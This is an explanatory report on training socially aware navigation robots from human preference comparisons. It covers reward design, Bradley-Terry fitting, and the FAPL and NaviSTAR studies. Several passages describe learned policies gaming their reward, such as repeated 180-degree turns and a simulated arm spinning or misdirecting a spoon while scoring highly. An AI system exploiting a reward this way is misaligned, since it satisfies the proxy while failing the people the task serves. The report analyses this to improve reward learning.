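# Learning socially aware robot navigation from human preference feedback

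## Why ask people to judge a robot's movements?

Socially aware robot navigation deals with robots that share space with people, such as parcel carriers in apartment buildings, guide robots in shopping malls and care robots in nursing homes. Such a robot has to reach its goal without hitting anyone and move in ways that people nearby find comfortable and appropriate. Engineers can state the goal and define a collision, but nobody has written down what counts as comfortable or appropriate, so researchers try to learn it from people. One way is to show people how a robot moved, ask them which of two trips was better or how good a single trip was, and train the robot on their answers.

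*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) shows why people's judgements are useful even in an ordinary corridor. The study tested a parcel robot for a residential development in Japan, 65 cm wide and 125 cm high, which travels down hallways at 0.4 metres per second. Forty-two company employees played a resident walking towards the robot, which either kept going along one wall, slowed down, stopped, or started in the middle and moved to the side. They rated it safest and smoothest when it moved aside while they were still 8 m away; the stopping and slowing robots reacted only at 1.2 m. The researchers chose 8 m by trial and error, after a pilot with ten people in which moving aside at 6 m felt uncomfortably close and doing so at 10 m confused some of them. The result did not carry over to a blind corner, where no behaviour was clearly best. Some participants wanted the robot to hold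 a smooth course and let them give way, while others wanted a visible sign that it had noticed them.

When two neighbours are standing a little apart in the corridor, the robot may pass between them only if they are not talking to each other, as Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) note in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*.

Drivers have lanes, traffic lights and right-of-way laws, but a robot in a corridor has none of these. In *ACME*, a dataset of robots among pedestrians in five countries, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the norms for moving among pedestrians are rarely documented and change from place to place. People keep right on walkways in the United States, Spain and Germany, and left in Singapore, Japan and India. A fixed minimum distance may work in a sparse hall but fail in a packed one, where the robot finds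 no permissible move and freezes. How a robot should move also depends on its errand. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness comes second.

People may also expect different things of a machine than of each other. For *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport terminal. When everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, those who imagined themselves on foot wanted the cart on the left, most often citing the road rule that faster vehicles keep left. In *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023) chose the term "socially aware" over "social navigation"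 because it does not require a robot to move as a human would.

### The reward that engineers write

To train a robot, engineers first turn a trip into numbers. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, the state at each moment consists of the position, velocity and radius of the robot and of every person around it, plus the robot's goal and preferred speed. An action is a velocity, chosen from 80 combinations of five speeds and 16 directions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions on one trip, and a segment is a short piece of it. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick its next action from what it observes. A reward function assigns a number r to each state and action. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later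 rewards count for less.

Trial and error includes collisions, so this training usually happens in simulation, where two established models are used to simulate the pedestrians. In the social force model of Helbing and Molnár, a pedestrian moves as if one force pulled them towards their destination while others pushed them away from people and obstacles. At every step, ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance) gives each agent the velocity closest to its preferred one that avoids collisions in the near future, assuming the other agents do their share of the avoiding. Either model can also steer the robot. Chen and colleagues simulated their crowds with ORCA, and *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses the social force model. Neither model simulates annoyance, so the robot can learn about comfort only through the reward.

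Chen and colleagues took their reward from earlier work, and many crowd-navigation papers use the same one. It has four cases, in which d is the smallest gap in metres between the robot and any person during the last time step.

| What happened in the time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot hit someone (d < 0) | −0.25 |
| The robot came within 0.2 m of someone | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reached its goal | +1 |
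| Anything else | 0 |

The penalty for closeness is therefore 0.1 when the robot almost touches a person, 0.05 at 10 cm, and zero at 20 cm or more. The field relies on the work of the anthropologist Edward Hall on personal space, which put the edge of the intimate zone at about 0.45 m, so a robot can travel well inside that zone without penalty. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still used the same numbers, although its evaluation counts any approach within 0.5 m as discomfort.

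Suppose two people stand talking between the robot and its goal. The robot can drive between them, 25 cm from each, and arrive after 10 seconds, or go round them and arrive after 12. Chen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which applies once per second at a preferred speed of 1 metre per second. Driving between them then scores 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and the detour scores 0.9¹², about 0.28, so a policy that maximises this reward drives between them.

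Many other behaviours also earn a reward of zero. A robot that brakes hard a metre from someone scores the same at that moment as one that stops smoothly. It isn't penalised for coming up close behind a person or cutting in front of them, provided the gap stays above 20 cm. Robots can also learn unnatural manoeuvres that score well, such as repeatedly turning through 180 degrees to stay clear of people. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) calls this reward exploitation.

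Engineers can add terms to the reward to encourage social behaviour, and this works for a single norm. The reward in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes a penalty whenever another agent approaches on the wrong side within a marked zone ahead of the robot. The trained policy passed on the right in all the validation cases, and changing the zones produced a robot that keeps left. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost function with separate terms for personal space, approaching from behind, the passing side, oncoming walkers, cutting in front, splitting groups and jerky motion. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) surrounds each simulated pedestrian with a smooth field of discomfort based on Hall's zones and penalises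 the robot for moving deeper into it. The resulting robots respected personal space better and moved more smoothly, and stayed competitive at reaching the goal.

So the handcrafted approach can go well beyond 20 cm. Its weakness is in how the terms are weighted against each other. Soualhi and colleagues gave the intimate zone a weight of 0.50, the personal zone 0.30, the social zone 0.15 and the public zone 0.05, and multiplied the whole by 15. These weights are sensible, but engineers chose them, and the metrics that improved measure much the same things as the reward. Someone has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to spare two people an interruption, and the people in the corridor are obvious candidates.

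### Showing and judging

People can teach a robot to navigate by demonstrating or by judging its movements. In a demonstration, someone walks the route or steers the robot along it. A program then either copies the recorded actions (imitation learning) or infers a reward function under which those actions would have been good choices (inverse reinforcement learning). In the other method, the robot produces the movements, and a rater either picks the better of two trajectories or segments (a comparison) or scores a single one (a rating). A statistical model then turns the answers into a preference reward, which can replace or supplement the task reward that engineers wrote for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions.

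People can judge a robot's movements without being able to drive it. This matters most for robot arms, because people often find machines with many joints too difficult to operate by hand, according to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020). Wheeled robots are easier to steer, but Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) report in *CHOP* that recordings of people driving them contain joystick noise, delays, operator habits and poor choices. In the same study, raters who saw the recorded trajectory next to alternatives for the same camera image sometimes preferred an alternative.

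People can also judge bad behaviour, which demonstrations rarely show. Demonstrators try to do the job well, so their recordings contain few collisions, near misses or recoveries from a mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy learned from such data may be considerate and still unsafe, because the data has no examples of what to avoid. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in sidewalk delivery robots in *From Imitation to Alignment*. A policy that only imitates may fail in dangerous situations that the demonstrations do not cover, and it struggles to recover once it has drifted into one. A rater who sees a robot squeeze past a pushchair can mark that trip as the worse of two, so nobody has to demonstrate the mistake deliberately.

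A recording of a pedestrian shows how that person walks, which can differ from how they want a robot to move around them. The best-known evidence for this kind of difference comes from cars. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride as passengers in simulated self-driving cars, one of which reproduced the student's own driving without their knowledge. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also misjudged how they drove. The style they liked best correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs (r = 0.86), but the believed style correlated only weakly with their real one (r = 0.40). A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), likewise found that most participants favoured a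 passive style and only some wanted a copy of their own.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to corridors. Basu and colleagues had a small sample, found a significant difference in only two of the four driving tasks, and studied passengers, whereas people in a corridor are bystanders. The argument also applies more strongly to footage of pedestrians, which shows only how humans behave, than to demonstrations by a skilled operator, who can steer the actual robot and show how it should behave.

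### What judgements cost

Choosing between two trajectories is easy, but the choice yields at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note, and it yields that much only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a program could already predict the answer with 90 per cent confidence, the rater's choice adds less than half a bit. Ten perfect answers can distinguish at most 1,024 candidate reward functions. A demonstration of 40 steps, with 80 possible actions at each, could in theory carry some 250 bits. The true figure is far lower because most steps follow from the one before, but a demonstration still carries much more information than a single choice.

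Each answer carries little information, so many comparisons are needed. Seneviratne and colleagues used four candidate trajectories for each of 187,920 scenes. Four candidates make six pairs, which gave 1,127,520 comparisons, judged by eight people. Few robotics groups have the resources for that, and some do without people altogether. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, cite the labour of labelling and the subjectivity of human labellers as reasons to use a simulated rater, a program that answers by fixed rules. Theirs picks the segment without a collision. If collisions don't separate the two segments, it picks the one with more progress towards the goal, and it adjusts the strength of the preference for time spent dangerously close to pedestrians. This takes little labour and is perfectly consistent, but the judgments again depend on the engineers' own list of norms. They reflect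 split conversations or sudden stops only when those happen to coincide with one of the rules.

Raters can also judge only what they see. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study: they learned which of a few driving styles people liked best, which may not be the style people wanted. With a robot in training, the problem is most severe at the start, when its policy is close to random. Wang and colleagues point out that such a robot visits few kinds of situation and behaves incoherently, so raters have little basis for judging which of its movements are more polite. Before asking raters any questions, they therefore rewarded the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it would have more varied behaviour to show. They also had people steer it through some good trips with a keyboard, and added these demonstrations to the same pool of trajectories. Raters judged them alongside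 the robot's own attempts and could mark down a clumsy one.

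## How do comparisons become a driving policy?

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, describes the loop usually used to train a robot this way. Each round improves the policy under the current reward function, then uses people's new answers to improve the reward function. Developers of large language models use the same general method, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits it with much of their success in steering those models.

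In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) simulated a room where Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, had to reach a star while moving among three people. They showed pairs of short videos of the simulation to raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters had to imagine being the people in the room and pick the video they preferred, considering both their comfort and how well the robot did its job. Each rater judged 20 pairs, so a group of 20 raters produced 400 comparisons. Raters could answer "none" if they couldn't decide, and did so in 13.75 per cent of cases.

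### Fitting a reward to the answers

To learn from these answers, the program needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Let R_A be the total reward of trajectory A, meaning the sum of r over all its steps, and R_B the total for B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

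P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is 0.5 if the totals are equal, 0.73 if A leads by 1, and 0.95 if A leads by 3. Under this model, raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring trajectory, and they do so more often when the totals are close.

The program starts with an arbitrary reward function and adjusts it until its predictions fit the answers. It measures the misfit with the cross-entropy loss, which for one query is

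loss = −[y · ln P(A preferred) + (1 − y) · ln P(B preferred)]

Here y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the rater's answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave that answer only 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Holk and colleagues set y to 0.5 for ties. The loss is then lowest when the model gives each option a probability of 0.5, so training on a tie moves the two totals closer together.

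Suppose a robot can pass someone in a hallway in two ways. On trip A it leaves 0.5 m of clearance and arrives after 8 seconds. On trip B it leaves 1.2 m and takes 10 seconds. The current reward function gives 2 points per metre of clearance and 0.5 points for each second under 10.

R_A = 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0

R_B = 2 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.4

B leads by 0.4, so the model gives a probability of about 0.60 that the rater will prefer B.

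The rater answers "B". The program then takes one step of gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Each weight changes by the step size (0.5), times the probability the model gave to the wrong answer (0.40), times B's value minus A's value for that weight's feature. B had 0.7 m more clearance and saved 2 fewer seconds.

New weight on clearance = 2 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.7 ≈ 2.14

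New weight on time saved = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.40 × 2 ≈ 0.10

With these weights, B leads by 1.30, and the predicted probability of "B" rises to about 0.79. If the rater had called it a tie, the weights would have moved the other way, to about 1.97 and 0.60, and the probability would have dropped to 0.54.

One answer has cut the value of a saved second from 25 cm of clearance to less than 5 cm. The weight on time changed most because the trips differed by 2 seconds but only 0.7 m of clearance. This answer alone isn't enough to determine whether the rater wanted more room or just didn't mind the delay. For that, the program needs other pairs, such as two trips that take the same time but have different clearances.

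In practice the reward function is usually a neural network that takes the state and action and outputs a number. The program fits it the same way, but with thousands of weights instead of two.

### What comparisons leave open

Because the model uses only differences in total reward, many reward functions fit the same answers equally well. For example, adding 0.2 to the reward of every step in two 20-step segments raises both totals by 4, so the difference and the model's prediction stay the same. But adding a constant to every step does change the difference between whole trips of different durations. If the robot takes one step per second, trip A has 8 steps and trip B has 10, so adding a constant c changes the difference by 2c. Subtracting 0.2 from every step would wipe out B's original lead of 0.4.

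Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change the policy that the program trains. If each step gives a small positive reward and the trip ends at the goal, the robot can increase its total reward by taking longer to arrive. If each step gives a small negative reward, the robot has a reason to hurry, and if a collision also ends the trip, crashing early may even give it a higher total.

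The comparisons also determine the scale of the reward only loosely. Doubling both weights in the example doubles B's lead to 0.8 and raises the predicted probability that the rater picks B from 0.60 to 0.69. More consistent answers therefore lead to a larger fitted difference in reward. If a simulated rater always picked the wider pass, the difference would grow without limit unless the engineers stopped the fitting or penalised large weights. A robot that follows only the preference reward behaves the same at any scale, but the scale matters when engineers combine that reward with a second one.

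Summing the rewards in a segment also assumes that people judge the segment only by the reward collected within it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points to doubts about this. A robot hemmed in by a crowd may collect almost no reward even when waiting is its best option. A rater who sees this may still prefer it to a robot that made poor use of an empty hall. If raters judge this way, the fitted function measures how good each action was compared with the alternatives at that moment, and the program wrongly uses it as a reward. Some methods, such as the Preference Transformer, the reward model that Chen and colleagues use in *SPLC*, let some moments of a segment count more than others in the sum.

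### Credit for the wrong feature

A reward function can predict the raters' answers accurately and still produce a bad robot. Suppose the robots that leave people plenty of room in the videos also tend to drive slowly. Raters choose them for the room, but the reward function may give high scores to slowness instead, since both explain the answers. A policy trained on that reward could drive slowly right beside people. Researchers call this reward misidentification, or reward confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar mistake in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents could learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

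Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem with simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward function and had a program generate 52,326 comparisons from it. They fitted a reward function to the comparisons, trained one policy on the fitted reward, and trained another directly on the true reward.

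| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly in the test | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning had worked, because the bad policies scored highly on the learned reward. In the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the good policy only 3.4. The failing arm had folded up and was spinning very fast. Speed correlated slightly with success in the training data, and no example showed an arm spinning that fast, so the reward function had not been trained to penalize it. In the feeding task, nearly all the examples brought the spoon to the mouth from in front. The learned reward kept increasing as the spoon moved further in that direction, and the robot carried it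 towards the back of the person's head.

This makes accuracy on held-out comparisons a poor predictor of how a robot will drive. Tien and colleagues found that when they added errors and other human-like noise to the answers, accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some reward functions with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. Leaving irrelevant measurements out of the reward function's input helped greatly in the reaching task.

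Omitting a relevant input did the most damage. When the reward function in the feeding task had no information about the food, the success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward also lacked this information, yet its success rate was 99 per cent. A reward function may therefore need inputs that the policy can do without.

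The experiments used robot arms and computer-generated answers, but the same mistake could easily happen in corridors. The usual description of pedestrians by position, velocity and radius leaves out whether two of them are talking. If raters mark a robot down for driving through a conversation, training can only link the low rating to something in the reward function's input, such as a narrow gap between two people standing still. The robot might then refuse to pass between strangers waiting for a lift.

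One remedy is to ask the raters again. Once the arm has started to spin, people can compare spinning with reaching, and the next version of the reward function will be trained on their answers too. Tien and colleagues recommend repeating the questions in this way but made only a preliminary test of it. They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the situations in the training data, and performance got even worse.

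Holk and colleagues let half of their 40 raters type an explanation after each choice, and these raters did so in 61 per cent of the cases where they had a preference. The language model GPT-4 then sorted each explanation by feature (distance to the goal, distance to people or speed), by whether the rater approved, and by whether the value was high or low. If a rater praised the robot for staying far from people, the program raised the reward at the moment in the chosen segment when that distance was greatest. GPT-4 identified the features correctly in about 86 per cent of cases when checked against a human labeller, but raters had not mentioned about 12 per cent of the features it named.

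The robot trained with explanations levelled off at a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for one trained on the same number of comparisons alone. That is a sizeable gain from typing a sentence or so. However, the evidence is reward curves, and new raters did not judge the two finished robots side by side, so it is hard to know how much of the gain people in the room would notice.

### Adding the task reward

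Comparisons are a roundabout way to teach a robot to reach its goal and not hit anyone, since engineers can define both. Many systems therefore keep the task reward and mix the preference reward into it:

r = λ · r_pref + (1 − λ) · r_task

With λ = 0 the robot follows only the engineers' reward, and with λ = 1 only the reward learned from raters. Marta (2025), in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, argues that a single reward cannot capture most human goals, and that most robot tasks already come with an objective such as reaching a waypoint. Some preference rewards would be useless without such an objective. The reward function in *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), learned from people's answers, scores a movement from the robot's camera image alone. It has no information about where the robot is going, so the destination has to come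 from elsewhere.

λ looks like a percentage of influence, but its effect depends on the scales of the two rewards. Suppose the preference reward can reach 1 at every step, a trip lasts 40 steps, and the task reward pays 1 on arrival. Leaving discounting aside, λ = 0.5 lets the preference reward contribute up to 20 points and the goal only half a point. For the two to carry equal weight, λ would have to be about 0.024. If the goal paid 20 instead of 1, the balance would lie at λ = 0.33. *EnQuery* (2024), for instance, uses 0.06 alongside a goal reward of 20, a number that means little outside that system.

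The scale of the preference reward grows with the consistency of the raters' answers, so replacing the raters can also shift the balance, even if λ stays the same. Engineers can reduce this problem by rescaling the preference reward to a fixed range before mixing. They still have to pick λ, most directly by trying several values and watching how the robots behave. So engineers still decide how much delay to accept for the sake of politeness, but they now do so once for the whole preference reward instead of separately for each norm.

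Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, built their method around this trade-off. They first trained a policy to maximize a predefined baseline reward, and only then asked people to compare pairs of trajectories. This avoids showing raters the aimless movements of an untrained robot and lets them focus on choices that the baseline reward leaves open. The drawback is that a competent policy tends to repeat the same behaviors. If it never stops to let someone pass, raters can't express a preference for waiting.

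They then trained a reward estimator on the answers and used it to produce Pareto-optimal policies, for which no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. In the hallway example, trip A is faster and trip B leaves more room, so both can be Pareto-optimal. A trip that took 11 seconds and left 1 m of clearance could not be Pareto-optimal, because B is better on both counts. Engineers can choose from the resulting range of compromises.

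Marta and colleagues trained a social navigation policy on comparisons collected from real people in a user study. The policy adjusted a social force model, which guided the robot to its goal among pedestrians. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) describes the result as a smooth transition between the raters' preferences and the baseline objectives. The design is cautious because a force that pushes the robot away from people remains part of the steering whatever the raters answer, but this also limits what their answers can change. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* keeps the adjustable balance but lets the policy drive the robot directly, and it also varies the influence of demonstrations.

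### Keeping old experience up to date

The reward function changes after every round of answers, which causes a problem for programs that learn from stored experience. These programs keep a replay buffer, in which each entry records a state, the robot's action, the reward and the next state. After an update, the stored rewards are out of date. In the hallway example, trip A scored 2.0 points before the rater's answer and 1.27 after it. A program that kept the old number would train the policy on two conflicting reward functions at once.

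The solution is to relabel the buffer by running the new reward function over every stored state and action and overwriting the old rewards. The states and actions are still valid, so relabelling requires no new robot trips or human answers. PEBBLE, a general method for learning from comparisons, combined relabelling with an initial phase of free exploration, and Seneviratne and colleagues credit the combination with making better use of the data. Wang and colleagues apply the same technique to their pool of robot attempts and keyboard demonstrations.

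Some programs have no old rewards to correct. Holk and colleagues trained their policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns from recent experience and then discards it. In their social navigation experiment, they also fitted the reward function only once, from a single batch of answers, before training the robot for 500,000 time steps. This is simpler, and the raters can finish in one sitting. But if the policy learns a strange way to score well halfway through training, there are no new ratings to penalise it.

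### Rare collisions

The videos in an ordinary query show trips that have already happened, while a robot in a corridor has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Squeezing past a group might go well 99 times in 100 and end in a bump once. Most methods assume that people weigh each outcome in proportion to its probability, which economists call expected utility. If a quick squeeze is worth 1 point, a bump is worth −20 and a safe detour is worth 0.7, then squeezing past has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79, slightly more than the detour.

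Psychologists have long found that people do not choose like this. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, holds that people typically give rare events more weight than their probability justifies and mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, a study from July 2026, brings the theory into the Bradley-Terry model. Its only change to the model is to replace each action's expected utility with a value that includes both effects.

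In the milder of the study's two settings, a 1 per cent chance of a loss counts as about 5.7 per cent, and losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. This makes the squeeze worth about −0.84 and the detour 0.73, so the rater clearly prefers the detour. A program that assumes expected utility can account for such a strong preference only by raising the penalty for a bump from 20 to about 186. No single penalty can fit both rare and more common risks, because a 10 per cent chance counts as about 17 per cent, which is a much smaller exaggeration.

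The study tested this in simulated corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces. The robot could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, the researchers ran the simulation 50 times and recorded the closest approach to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions. Simulated raters then compared the actions. Some followed expected utility and others followed prospect theory, with either mild or strong sensitivity to risk. One learning program assumed expected utility, and another estimated the rater's attitude to risk together with the reward.

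The researchers measured regret, the value the rater would lose by letting the program choose in a new scene. When the simulated rater followed expected utility, the program that assumed expected utility did better, because the program that allowed for risk attitudes had extra parameters to estimate for no benefit. When the rater followed prospect theory, the program that allowed for risk attitudes had much lower regret, which kept falling with more comparisons, while the other program's regret stayed at a higher level.

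As expected, each program did best with the kind of rater it was designed for. The more useful finding is that more data did not make up for a wrong assumption about the rater. No people took part, so the experiment cannot settle which assumption fits people near robots. Regret also takes the rater's attitude to risk as the standard. An engineer might prefer to treat the exaggeration of rare events as an error, keep only the learned values and weight outcomes in proportion to their probability. The program based on prospect theory would allow this, because it estimates the values and the risk attitude separately.

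Testing the idea on people would require a different kind of query, one that shows raters the spread of possible outcomes or tells them the odds. A video of a single trip shows only whether a collision happened on that trip, so raters' answers about it cannot reveal how they weigh a rare outcome.

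## What have robots trained on comparisons done among people?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues built a complete preference-learning loop for a robot in a crowd, called feedback-efficient active preference learning (FAPL). "Active" means that the program picks the pairs it shows to raters. As far as they knew, they were the first to use active preference learning for socially aware navigation, though Choi, Dance and colleagues had already used people's preferences to adapt a navigation policy that could follow many different reward functions, in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (2020).

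FAPL has no task reward, so the raters had to teach the robot to reach its goal and avoid collisions as well as to be polite.

### How FAPL learned

The authors first steered a simulated robot to its goal 500 times with a keyboard. The program stored each state, action and next state, but no reward, which was to come from the raters.

The robot then explored on its own for 3,000 episodes, or simulated trips. Its reward at this stage was ln(1 + D), where D is the average distance between the current state and the most similar states it had already visited. A state just like earlier ones earns ln 1 = 0, and one at an average distance of 4 earns ln 5, about 1.6. This reward doesn't depend on the goal or on anyone's comfort. The robot moved incoherently in the first 1,000 episodes, so the program didn't show them to raters, but it later used them to train the policy.

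Next, ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons, each between two segments of 35 steps, or about 15 seconds of movement. Watching them all at normal speed would take about 12.5 hours, or 75 minutes per rater if they shared the work equally. The program mostly selected pairs for which its current reward function could not predict the answer, and it fitted the reward function with the Bradley-Terry model.

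Wang and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adjusts two neural networks in turn. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy itself, and training shifts it towards actions with high estimates. The algorithm also adds a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, so that the robot doesn't settle too early on one way round a crowd. Because soft actor-critic can learn from old experience, the demonstrations and exploratory trips were still useful at this stage.

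### Results in simulation

The simulated space measured 22 by 20 metres. The robot had a 90-degree field of view and received people's positions and headings, but not their speeds. ORCA steered the pedestrians, who avoided each other but did not react to the robot. This kept the robot from learning to push through and make everyone else yield.

Wang and colleagues compared FAPL with three policies trained on the handcrafted reward with the 0.2 m threshold. SARL is the policy from *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, CADRL is an older method, and RGL predicts how the crowd will move and plans ahead. They also trained APL, a version of FAPL without the demonstrations and exploration, on another 1,500 comparisons. They ran each policy through 500 new scenarios for each crowd size and measured the share of time the robot spent within 0.3 m of someone.

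| Policy | Seconds to goal with 5 / 10 / 15 people | Time too close with 5 / 10 / 15 people |
|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 29.4 / 34.7 / 41.3 | 20.3% / 25.8% / 43.5% |
| SARL | 27.3 / 32.5 / 38.7 | 13.7% / 17.2% / 25.1% |
| RGL | 22.9 / 27.4 / 32.7 | 28.8% / 35.4% / 47.4% |
| APL | 24.2 / 28.7 / 31.9 | 2.9% / 4.3% / 6.1% |
| FAPL | 25.3 / 30.1 / 34.1 | 1.8% / 2.5% / 4.8% |

With 15 pedestrians, FAPL was too close to someone 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.1 per cent for SARL, and arrived 4.6 seconds sooner. RGL was slightly faster than FAPL but spent almost half its time too close to people. CADRL's time of 41.3 seconds seems to conflict with the 40-second limit on those trips. The researchers also tested ORCA as a way to steer the robot, but left it out of this comparison because it collided with pedestrians so often. ORCA relies on pedestrians to help avoid collisions, and these did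 not.

The demonstrations and exploration made little difference to the final result. APL, which had neither, closed 19 of the 20.3 percentage points between SARL and FAPL and reached the goal about two seconds sooner than FAPL. They did more to speed up learning. FAPL started worse than APL, but overtook it after about 3,000 training episodes and reached its best performance much sooner. Wang and colleagues removed both at once, so their experiment cannot separate their effects. They also did not train a policy on the demonstrations alone.

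### Did the comparisons make the difference?

The gap between FAPL and SARL is large, but the two differ in more than the source of their reward. SARL's penalty starts at 0.2 m, whereas the test counted everything under 0.3 m. A robot that passed people at 0.25 m would incur no distance penalty in training, but every pass would count against it in the test. Some of SARL's 25.1 per cent may come from passes between 0.2 and 0.3 m, but the paper does not report how much.

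This arguably shows what is wrong with handcrafted rewards, since engineers picked 0.2 m, people want more room, and the raters supplied the correction. But engineers could make the same correction by changing one number. To show that the comparisons taught something more, one would have to retrain SARL with a penalty starting at 0.3 m or more and see how much of the gap remained.

FAPL also used a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, while the other policies used the training methods from their original papers. Some of those methods were also poorly suited to the test conditions. Wang and colleagues attribute RGL's poor results to its need for an all-round view and precise pedestrian speeds. The study lacks a comparison with soft actor-critic trained on a handcrafted reward, using the same network and field of view as FAPL.

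The authors also gave the demonstrations themselves, knowing what a good result would look like. This could have helped FAPL, but it can't explain much of FAPL's lead in simulation, because APL did nearly as well without demonstrations.

### Ten people and a real robot

Wang and colleagues also tested FAPL, APL and SARL on a real robot. Ten participants, with an average age of about 22, walked between set points in an open space of about 23 by 16 metres while the robot crossed the same space. Two groups each encountered all three policies in three scenarios, for 18 tests in total. The order was random, and the participants didn't know which policy controlled the robot. After each test, they rated the robot for comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5.

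The researchers separated participants who had been within 0.6 m of the robot for more than two seconds from the rest. Those who came close scored FAPL clearly higher on both comfort and naturalness. The others gave all three policies middling scores for comfort, which the researchers attributed to a lack of direct experience. The two groups largely agreed on naturalness, because the robot made a noise when it stopped suddenly and people further away noticed it.

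It makes sense to ask the people who had an encounter to judge it, but the robot's behaviour affects who has one. If a policy steers round people early, fewer of them come within 0.6 m, and those it avoided most successfully are treated as having too little experience to judge. The ratings from close encounters may therefore come from different people and situations for each policy. With only ten participants and no reported significance test, the result is encouraging but weak.

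In the interviews, one participant said they preferred FAPL because it "turned right to give me enough space before I got close to it". Another noticed that it went round the crowd from the start, while SARL drove into the middle. A third found SARL's sudden stops unnerving and annoying.

A safety rule caused at least some of those stops. To protect the hardware, Wang and colleagues made the robot halt whenever a policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees. In simulation a robot could change direction instantly, so a policy could learn to turn sharply without penalty and then stop repeatedly on the real machine. The complaints still count somewhat against SARL, since people would probably dislike constant sharp turns too. But participants were judging the policy and the safety rule together, which put the policy with the sharpest turns at the greatest disadvantage.

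### NaviSTAR

A year later, *NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by the same three researchers and a fourth colleague, combined FAPL's training method with a more elaborate neural network. This network is a transformer, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input. One part of the network relates the robot and all the pedestrians to one another at each moment, a second processes the past movements of each, and a third combines the results. Past movements matter because they can show that a wide gap between two people is about to close.

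More than ten people gave 5,000 comparisons for the training, over three times as many as FAPL used. To evaluate the policies in simulation, the researchers invented a "social score", which is roughly

100 × (0.35 × speed + 0.65 × comfort − 0.25 × failure rate)

The speed term is higher for shorter trips. The comfort term depends on how close the robot comes to people once it is within 0.45 m of them. Collisions and time-outs both count as failures, but a policy that failed on one trip in ten would lose only 2.5 points through the failure term. A high social score therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and the researchers report success rates separately.

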